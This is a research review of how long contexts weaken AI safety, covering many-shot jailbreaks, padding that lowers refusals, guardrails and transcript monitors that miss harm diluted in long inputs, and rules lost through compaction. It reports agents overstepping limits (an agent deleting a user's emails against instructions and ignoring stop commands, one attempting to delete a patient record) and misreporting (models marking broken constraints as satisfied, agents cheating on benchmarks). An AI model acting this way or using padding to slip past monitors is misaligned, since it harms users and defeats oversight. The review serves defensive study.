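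Safety training may explain the first of these puzzles. Before instruction tuning, harmful pairs led Llama 3.1 8B to give more harmful answers than harmless pairs did, as in-context learning predicts. After tuning, harmless pairs led to more. Meta had reported that fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1's resistance to many-shot attacks, so the tuned model may treat a run of harmful answers, but not harmless text, as a sign of an attack. Harmful examples would then no longer count as evidence for the ill-behaved component, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues would not apply.

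The results also conflict less with the power law of Anil and colleagues than they first appear to, because the two studies used different measures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as the number of harmful examples grew, while attack success stayed near zero. The examples made a harmful answer more probable, but not probable enough for the model to produce one.

Anil and colleagues found that examples on varied subjects worked much better than examples on one subject, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Kim's team suspects the results differ because its examples came mostly from public datasets, whereas Anil's team generated new ones with a model that lacked safety training.

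In-context learning still explains well the steady effect of harmful examples on Claude 2.0 and other early models, and the behavior of the untuned Llama. But it can't explain why a model complies with a harmful request after pages of placeholder text. At least one other process must be involved, and the model may be failing to process its input properly rather than learning from it.

### Padding an agent's task

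Hadeliya and colleagues came closer to testing harmless text by itself. They gave agents harmful AgentHarm tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding, and tried 800,000 tokens with one model. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would result from the padding rather than poor planning.

The table compares the results without padding to those with the most random padding they tried, except where it gives another length.

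| Agent | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, to 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, to 200,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% to 10% (abstract) or 40% (main text) | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5, to 150,000 tokens | Stayed very high | Stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |

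Refusals change in different directions in different models. They rise in GPT-4.1-nano and jump late in DeepSeek-V3.1, whereas if length simply wore away safety training, they would fall in every model, though perhaps at different rates. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' safety training may be responsible, in which case a fix developed for one model might not work for another.

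The results also varied with the type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano began to refuse more tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities at about 50,000 tokens, earlier than for other categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused no disinformation or copyright tasks at any length.

### Separating lost competence from lost safety

An agent does harm only if it attempts a harmful task and is able to carry it out. This gives a rough formula for the harm score:

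harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × average score on the tasks it attempts

The formula is approximate because an agent that refuses partway through can earn partial credit. It also requires an estimate of the agent's competence at harmful tasks, and the obvious choice is its score on similar harmless tasks.

For GPT-4.1-nano, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens. This roughly threefold fall matches the one Hadeliya and colleagues measured in the model's score on harmful tasks. Lower competence accounts for a factor of 2 and additional refusals for a factor of about 1.6. A tester who looked only at refusals would attribute the whole fall to safety training. At 800,000 tokens, the refusal rate was lower than at 200,000, but the agent's abilities had declined further.

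Grok 4 Fast's competence was zero at 200,000 tokens, so the formula gives zero whichever refusal figure is right. The more worrying range is from about 5,000 tokens, where refusals began to fall, to 50,000, after which the agent's performance collapsed. In that range, the agent's score on harmful tasks stayed close to its score without padding, so the drop in refusals doesn't seem to have led to much additional harm.

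DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to a real loss of safety, because its harm score rose at lengths where it could still do harmless tasks, but the rise was small. GPT-5's harm score started so low that it had little room to fall. Without results on harmless tasks beyond 10,000 tokens, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-5 scored low on harmful tasks at greater lengths because it refused them or because it failed at them.

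A good test therefore needs harmless tasks with the same tools, padding and position in the prompt as the harmful ones. If an agent can still complete the harmless tasks but completes more of the harmful ones than before, it has become less safe. If its scores on both collapse, it has mostly become less capable, regardless of how its refusal rate changes. The test also needs to count refusals of harmless tasks separately, because Grok 4 Fast sometimes refused them, and such a refusal can look like an inability to do the task.

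This control matters most when the harm score is low. An agent that completes a harmful task has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may be either safe or incapable. The difference matters because an incapable agent may become dangerous when its developer improves its handling of long inputs.

### Realistic padding and late refusals

Random tokens may exaggerate the loss of competence. Hadeliya and colleagues compared types of padding on harmful tasks, where a higher score means more harm. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, then with Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the task, then with random tokens. It scored lowest with descriptions of other tasks, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore them. An agent with a context full of readable prose may therefore remain more dangerous than the results with random tokens suggest. The comparison didn't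 include program code or tool output, which fill much of the context in real agent runs.

In the main experiments, the harmful task came before the padding. When the padding came first, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly. The published refusal rates therefore describe an agent that reads a request and then up to 200,000 tokens of padding before acting, rather than one that receives the request at the end of a long session.

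*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that the position of a harmful request within a long harmless text also affects whether a model complies. It counted only actionable answers as successes. Models complied most often when the request came at the start and much less often when it came at the end. Models may recognize a request most reliably at the end. If so, studies that always put the harmful question last, as Kim and colleagues did, probably underestimate the effect of harmless text.

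An agent that refuses only after several tool calls may already have searched for a victim's details or sent data to an outside service. These delayed refusals were a small minority, but Hadeliya and colleagues found that their share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They suggest that the agents noticed the harmful purpose only when they reached an obviously harmful step. Two agents with the same refusal rate could therefore do different amounts of harm, and a safeguard that checks only the first or final response would miss the difference.

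GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative instead of declining outright, and the usual judge failed to classify many of these replies as refusals. The researchers switched to a stronger judge with stricter instructions for that model.

### Long documents on harmful subjects

People usually give a model a long document because they want it to work on the contents, and they rarely fill the context with random tokens or unrelated novels. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this ordinary use. Workers searched the web for documents on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and racial bias, and wrote instructions that might lead a model to respond unsafely. Its 1,543 cases cover seven categories of harm and average 5,424 words of context. The documents are ordinary web pages and don't show an assistant complying with harmful requests.

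The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 and earlier, placing the instruction either before or after the document. A response counted as safe if a judge built from GPT-4o mini approved it, and the judge agreed with human labels on 92% of a set of 500 responses. Only the two Claude 3.5 models gave safe responses more than 55% of the time. Every model gave safe responses less often with the document than with the instruction alone.

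Part of that drop comes from the scoring. With a document, a model had to respond safely in both positions to pass, but without one it had to respond safely only once. If the document had no effect and the two results were independent, a model that was safe 90% of the time would respond safely in both positions only 81% of the time. The table applies this calculation to five of the models.

| Model | Safe without document | Safe with document, both positions | Expected from the double test alone |
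|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 77% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 40% | 54% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 13% | 55% |

The last column is an extreme case, because a model that responds safely in one position will probably do so in the other. Still, the double test could explain nearly all of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, but it can't explain the drop for Llama 3.1 8B, which was the second safest of the eight open models without documents and the second least safe with them.

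Models may also seem safer on short inputs partly because they are less able to do the task. An instruction to summarize or rewrite a document makes little sense without the document, so a model that receives only the instruction has less opportunity to write something harmful. With documents, the models were safe in 46% of question-answering cases on average, but in less than 30% of cases that asked them to summarize, rewrite, brainstorm or generate text.

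Lu and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a smaller experiment on 400 cases. They compared the original documents with unrelated ones and with strings of random words of the same total length. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the original documents. But the kind of text made relatively little difference in the Llama models, which suggests that the mere presence of a long text caused most of the loss of safety. Kim and colleagues also found the Llama models unusually sensitive to harmless filler, and here there was no hostile instruction to explain it.

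To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues cut 200 long documents down to their most relevant paragraphs and then gradually restored the rest. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, so a short relevant passage caused nearly all of their decline. A researcher who compared only "no document" with "long document" would wrongly attribute that decline to length.

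*LongSafety* (2024), an earlier and separate project with the same name, tested training methods. It found that combining short safety examples with general training on long inputs did not make models safe on long inputs, but that training on long safety examples helped.

### More recent models

Most newer models resist a harmful request surrounded by harmless text, at least when the request is explicit. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly studied harmful aims that a model has to assemble from fragments, where the results were much worse. As a control, they inserted 100 complete harmful requests at random points in the text of books and ended the prompt with a neutral question about the inserted material.

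With no surrounding text, none of the models fulfilled any of the requests. With 16,000 tokens of it, the average share of safe responses was 96%, and with 64,000 it was 95%. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell much further than average, to 72% and then 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%.

Since this test had no hostile instruction, it shows the effect of harmless text by itself better than the Llama experiments do. Up to 64,000 tokens, that effect was very small for most of these models. But the requests came from AdvBench, a well-known set from 2023 that developers may have trained their models to refuse. Fu and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe only if it got the judge's highest score for harm, so partly harmful answers counted as safe. The tests also stop far short of the million-token windows that the main commercial models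 now offer.

Some of the safe responses may also reflect a failure to find the request. Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects and checked whether OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b could still handle them. Its accuracy fell from 95% without surrounding text to 75% at 64,000 tokens, while its safety score on the harmful requests fell only from 100% to 99%. In perhaps a quarter of those safe responses at 64,000 tokens, the model would have failed even if it had tried to comply. Gemini 3 Flash's safety failures are less ambiguous, because it had to find the request to fulfill it.

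### Models that check for harm

Developers often use a separate model, called a guardrail, to detect harmful content in what users send or what the main model writes. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guardrails on harmful passages inside increasing amounts of harmless text. One of them, WildGuard-7B, detected 86% of the harmful inputs at about 250 tokens, 14% at 4,000 and less than 0.1% at 32,000. The detection rate of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell much less, from 84% to 69%.

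Here too, a guardrail's detection rate could fall because it has become more lenient or because it has stopped working. A lenient guardrail would approve almost everything, including nearly all the harmless inputs. At 32,000 tokens, WildGuard-7B recognized only 57% of the harmless inputs, down from 84%. It also labeled hardly anything harmful, so it must often have failed to return a usable verdict.

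*LongGuard* also compared adding harmless filler with repeating the harmful passage, which lengthens the input without diluting the harm. It concluded that dilution and length each contribute to the decline. Frontier models reviewing the work of other AI agents also miss dangerous actions more often when those actions come late in very long transcripts.

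## Why safety rules stated early stop governing later actions

A rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" or "back up a file before deleting it" can lose its influence while still in the context, or software can remove it from the context.

### Attention spread over more tokens

The simplest explanation for the loss of influence is attention dilution: because attention weights add up to 1, each token's share tends to shrink as the context grows. Suppose one token of a rule has a score that exceeds the score of every other token by s, and the others all have the same score. With N tokens in view, the formula for attention weights simplifies to

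w = e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

The table gives the rule token's weight for two values of s.

| Tokens in view | Lead of 5 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 6,000 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2% |

A lead of 10 gives the rule token about 22,000 times the weight of any other single token, but among a million tokens it still gets only 2% of the total weight.

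Training can counteract this. The lead a token needs to keep a given share of attention grows only with the logarithm of the context length, so a lead of about 17 would preserve the 96% share among a million tokens. A network trained on long inputs can learn to produce these larger leads, at least for the kinds of text it has learned to attend to.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a rule's share of attention can't rise as the context grows. The sum of exponentiated attention scores must not increase for the rule's tokens or decrease for the competing text. Real networks can break either condition because added text changes the queries and keys. A rule's share of attention also doesn't directly measure whether the model obeys it.

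Attention dilution directly affects only stated rules, since trained dispositions aren't tokens in the context. It could also weaken refusals indirectly, because a model has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse, and it reads the request through attention. This link is probably weak, since padding the context raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others.

### Positions beyond the training range

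Attention scores also depend on where tokens are. Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on the difference between their rotation angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens.

Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. Suppose one pair turns by 0.0001 radians per token. If the network is trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, the difference for this pair never exceeds 0.4 radians during training. At 100,000 tokens the difference can reach 10 radians, or more than one and a half full turns. The network wasn't trained on most of that range, so its scores for distant tokens may be erratic.

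Developers can stretch the encoding to avoid this. If they divide every position by 25, 100,000 positions fit into the range that used to hold 4,000. But neighboring tokens differ by a twenty-fifth of the original angle, so the network needs further training on long texts to tell them apart as well as before.

Imperfect stretching might explain some of the erratic behavior near the end of a model's window, such as the jump in compliance that Kim and colleagues found near 128,000 tokens, though they did not test this. It's a poor explanation for failures after a few thousand tokens, well within the range current models have trained on.

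### Length and the use of information

Early research on long contexts was about finding facts. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle. By that pattern, a rule at the start of a conversation should be among the easiest things to find.

A long context may make a model less accurate even when the model can find the information it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, a range that *Slipstream* (2026) cites as a reason to keep an agent's context short. Accuracy fell even when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens, which left the model able to attend only to the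 relevant ones. Diluted attention therefore can't explain that part of the loss. However, none of the tasks involved a safety rule.

### Rules that fade during a conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their instructions during a conversation. They gave two chatbots separate system prompts and had them talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers linked this drift to a decline in attention to the system prompt as the conversation grew. Changing the attention calculation to give the system prompt more weight reduced the drift, which is better evidence that attention matters than the decline alone.

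Models stop following some kinds of rules sooner than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes running 12 models through a scripted debugging session. On the second turn, the model reads a file with eight formatting rules. Three require something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five forbid something, such as bullet points. Some turns later, the user asks for a long report that tests all eight.

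Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed results showed this difference between bans and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, but that doesn't explain why only the bans faded, since all eight rules are in the same file. The bans may have faded because a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the rule against them, while every reply with an incident number gives the model another example to copy.

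In some runs, the software also gave the model descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens without adding any turns. Failures increased with the number of tokens, while the number of turns had almost no separate effect. Gamage also compared the cloud tools with neutral descriptions of similar length in two models, and content accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. This is compatible with dilution, because text that resembles the task can have higher scores and take more weight from the rule than equally long irrelevant text.

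Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them reliably. Nobody has yet shown that models stop following a rule against revealing passwords at the same rate, and safety training might well reinforce that rule.

### A long history and an unrepeated rule

Shen and colleagues tested rules with more serious consequences in SCARBench, a benchmark from October 2026. In each of its 103 scenarios, an agent gets a task with a safety rule and is later asked to resume the task. In one, the user wants the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The agent has simulated tools for both steps, and a program checks that it did both in that order. The other scenarios involve email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and running scripts.

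The researchers varied whether a long history separated the rule from the resumed task, and whether the user repeated the rule when resuming. The long histories contain 6,000 to 6,176 tokens of harmless conversation, in 56 to 160 messages, on subjects such as the literature of Kyoto. Each scenario has its own history, which is the same whether or not the user repeats the rule. Every model attempted every scenario five times in each of the four conditions.

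The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
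| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

Almost all of GPT-5.5's failures came when it had to recover a rule stated before a long history. Unsafe completions did not rise when the user repeated the rule after a long history, so length alone did not make the model worse at following rules. They also did not rise in short conversations without a reminder, which shows that the model could apply a rule from an earlier message.

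The interaction between length and repetition is therefore more informative than the effect of length alone. Comparing short and long conversations without reminders would have shown the same rise from 1% to 12.4%, but not that a reminder prevents it.

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. It broke the rule in 17.5% of long-history runs even when the user repeated the rule. This small model also made no meaningful progress in half the long-history runs without a reminder, so it seems to have lost much of its general competence.

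Runs vary at random, so Shen and colleagues also paired runs of the same scenario after the same long history, one with the reminder and one without. In 11.5% of GPT-5.5's pairs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%), the agent completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. For the other models, this share ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B.

Dilution in its simplest form doesn't explain these results. The formula above ignores position, so repeating the rule should help only a little, by adding more rule tokens to compete with the same 6,000 tokens. But the reminder prevented nearly all the additional failures in most models. Its tokens must get higher scores than those in the original rule, perhaps because they are more recent or in the same message as the request. Shen and colleagues did not measure attention, so they can't say which.

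The change of subject might also be the cause, rather than the number of tokens. A model that has spent dozens of messages discussing Kyoto may treat a request to delete a file as a fresh start. Researchers could separate these possibilities by using histories of the same length that stay on the subject of the task. All the rules have the form "do this before that", so the results may not apply to outright bans.

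### Reciting a rule while breaking it

If a model breaks a rule because it has lost track of the rule, it should also have trouble restating it. Kruthof (2026) tested this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, using a benchmark called DriftBench. In each of 2,116 runs, one of seven models received one of 38 research briefs with firm constraints, such as a maximum budget, and developed a proposal over six turns.

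In the neutral condition, the user only asked the model to continue. In the pressured condition, the user asked for changes such as a more novel idea or an additional component. The checkpointed condition was the same as the pressured one, except that the model paused twice to review the brief. In the baseline, the model wrote the whole proposal in one reply.

After each of the first five turns, the software copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the constraints. The models did so almost perfectly, and the few low scores came from replies that hit a length limit. The table gives the share of pressured runs in which the model could restate the constraints but its final proposal did not fully meet them. Two models judged the proposals separately.

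| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 96% |

Estimates of how common the problem is vary by judge, but every judge's ratings show it getting worse under pressure. By the Claude judge's ratings, 91% of the failures were mild, stretching a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters, who did not know which model or condition a proposal came from, found outright violations in 8% of the one-reply proposals they read and 37% of the pressured ones.

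Some failures occurred before the conversation grew, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in 42% of pressured runs on the first turn, 79% on the second and 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21%.

These results rule out forgetting in the ordinary sense, since the constraints were still in the context and the models could repeat them. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's window. But a weaker version of the attention account is still possible. A direct question about the constraints resembles the text of the brief, so it probably produces high attention scores for that text. A request for a more novel proposal doesn't resemble the brief, so the model may give the constraints little weight as it writes.

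Newer instructions also compete with older ones. If the user asks for another component, a model that adds it and exceeds the budget may be putting the latest request ahead of the budget. The checkpoint results support this explanation for some models. Checkpoints hardly changed the failure rate for Llama-3.3-70B (93% to 92%) or Flash-Lite (76% to 72%), though they lowered it for Qwen3-235B (55% to 36%). The reminders in SCARBench may have worked better because the rule didn't conflict with anything else the user wanted.

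The models' own checks rarely revealed the failures. The five commercial models' final checklists included 229 constraints that a judge considered stretched or broken, but the models marked 223 of them as satisfied.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in systems where several agents share work. They argue that a rule can remain in the prompt, and even in the final explanation, without affecting the action it was meant to control.

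### Rules removed by compaction

Compaction can cause the same kind of failure in a different way, because a rule left out of the summary disappears unless the software restores it from somewhere else.

Summaries tend to preserve what the agent needs for its next step. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts that agent systems use to compact their context and found that most call for decisions and next steps. An agent can continue a task without knowing what it is forbidden to do, so these summaries may leave the prohibitions out.

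Chen (2026) tested seven models in *Governance Decay*. An agent received a rule, did some harmless work, and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in context. After the history was compacted once, the violation rate averaged 30%, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Further tests on five of the models linked the violations to the missing rule. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, but the violation rate was 38% when the summary omitted it. In GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back reduced this to zero. The same model never broke the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. SCARBench found violations by the newer GLM-5.2 at about that length, but its histories consisted of unrelated conversation. Chen's consisted of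 the agent's work, which may have kept the rule relevant.

The quality of the summary affected the violation rate more than the choice of agent did. Across three agent models, violation rates ranged from 7% to 13% when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and from 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote it.

Compaction affected trained dispositions much less than stated rules. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models often follow without instructions, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. One would expect this difference if safety training stores such norms in the weights.

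*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more realistic tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

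Of the three rules, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. However, some agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain when the cheating began.

The same team looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Summaries preserved 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement from the files it has already written, but it usually can't recover an instruction to leave something alone that way.

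### The deleted inbox

The best-known case of a lost rule happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it not to act until she approved. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to her posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction.

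Yue twice told the agent to stop while it was deleting, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but it continued until she shut down its processes on her computer. Compaction of the original rule doesn't explain why these recent messages had no effect. The software may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have received them but not followed them.

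Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). Yue's question repeated the rule, so the agent could have given this answer even if the rule had been missing from its context until then.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reconstructed the incident with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and the same compaction prompt. In 100 sessions with a similar instruction, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, and a message that told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, it deleted emails in 30 of them.

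The summary preserved the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. The summary sometimes did more than omit the rule. In one session, it changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so a reminder to wait for permission would conflict with an apparent instruction to delete. Compaction is therefore a plausible cause of what happened to Yue, though the experiment can't show that it was the cause.

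In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries preserved 17% of rules on average, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. Their method probably explains part of the difference. They often joined unrelated conversations to reach 100,000 tokens and stated each rule once, so little else in the text showed that the rule still mattered. They also used mostly smaller models. When they used rules that already appeared in coding tasks, the best method preserved 29%.

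### Small risks over many actions

Even a low rate of failure matters for an agent that acts many times. Let ε be the smallest chance that the agent breaks a rule at any opportunity, given that it has not broken it so far. Shen and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation in n opportunities is then at least

1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing ε to 0.1% lowers it to about 10%.

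The formula assumes that the risk never falls below ε. That assumption fails if the user repeats the rule or if the agent moves on to tasks where it always behaves safely. If the risk starts at 50% and halves at each opportunity, the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule, however long it runs. The formula doesn't require the opportunities to be independent. The count n includes only opportunities to break the rule, such as deletions, and most messages don't present one.

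GPT-5.5's 12.4% from SCARBench is the wrong value for ε because it is an average over different scenarios. A model that always fails in one scenario out of eight and never fails in the others would also average about 12%. Users whose task falls in that one scenario would see a violation the first time, while everyone else would face no risk.

### Restating rules and checking actions

The remedy with the least overhead is to keep rules out of the text that compaction replaces. Chen copied each rule back into the context after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in all seven models. Rules in the system prompt also survived compaction when the software left that prompt intact. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to extract rules from the conversation and attach them to the summary, preserving more than 90% of the rules.

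Users have to know which instructions their software keeps when it compacts, or summarizes, a long conversation. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reloads its system prompt and the project's main instruction file after compaction. But it summarizes rules that apply only to certain folders along with the rest of the conversation, and reloads them only when it next opens a file they apply to.

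Saving a rule doesn't help if the model fails to apply it, and general reminders do little. Shen and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B to recover and follow any earlier requirements that still applied, and unsafe completions fell only from 31% to 28%. They had more success with a system in which a model reads every user message as it arrives and stores any lasting safety rule, along with the situations it applies to. When the user later starts or resumes a task, a model selects the matching rules and the software adds them to the request.

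A second layer then checks each action before the agent can carry it out. If the agent tries to delete a file without a backup, a conventional program makes the backup first or blocks the deletion. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B after a long history, with no reminder from the user.

| Protection | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Restored rules only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
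| Action checks only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

With both layers, GPT-5.5's unsafe completions fell from 12.4% to zero and its safe completions rose from 76% to 94%, so the system was not simply blocking everything. Llama-3.1-8B still completed 7% of tasks unsafely. The system needs an extra model call for every user message and another when a task begins, but the paper doesn't report the added time or money.

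The test also favors the system, because the same team designed both and every rule in the benchmark has a form that the system can store. Neither layer can enforce a rule correctly unless the first model recognizes it and translates it correctly.

Li and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the software keeps each rule as a signed record and blocks every critical action until it passes a check against the current records. Their guarantee requires every rule to have an accurate formal test. A ban on deleting files outside one folder is easy to test this way, but an instruction to avoid upsetting a client isn't, so the developer still has to rely on the model to apply it.

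## How a model's own earlier actions shape its later ones

In a long agent run, the model has written most of the context itself, and each of its earlier messages and tool calls is an example of how it behaves. Anil and colleagues showed that models copy patterns from examples an attacker supplies. If models also copy patterns from their own output, which researchers call self-conditioning, an early lapse makes later ones more likely.

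Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, and each violation in its history triples that chance. The first violation would take 100 steps on average, the second 33 more, the third 11 more, and the fourth about 4 more. A test that stops after 50 steps would find no violations about 60% of the time.

### From a refusal to an attempted deletion

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe a run in which a user asked an agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent could read and write files and run Python code. It first wrote that the deletion would be unethical and illegal, but over the next turns it read the patient database several times anyway. In the last turn shown, it tried to run code to remove the record from the file.

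Self-conditioning is one possible explanation. When the agent refused, its context contained a harmful request and no actions. After the first read, the context also contained an example of the agent working on that request. After several reads, it contained several tool calls and only one refusal, and deleting the record was the obvious next step in what now looked like ordinary database work.

A single run can't confirm this. An agent has to read a file before editing it, so the reads may have been steps toward a deletion that was likely from the start. To find out whether the history matters, researchers have to change only the history and keep the task the same.

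### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake.

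Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted the turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the previous total was wrong. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still somewhat lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, even though the length stayed the same.

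The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B also became less accurate as the share of planted errors in their history grew. Without planted errors, they were nearly perfect at turn 100, so scale had mostly solved the problem of length up to that point.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which reason privately before answering, were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than continue the text. The models may instead work out each answer afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without thinking, but in an agent this could remove a user's rules too.

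A model may resist copying a harmful act more strongly than it resists copying a wrong sum. According to *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can violate a policy even after a history in which every step was correct. An action that was right earlier can be wrong in a later case that merely resembles the first.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment firm

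Goal drift is an agent's movement away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks that suited one goal did not suit the other. Each step represented a quarter, in which the agent received new prices and bought or sold stocks with simulated tools.

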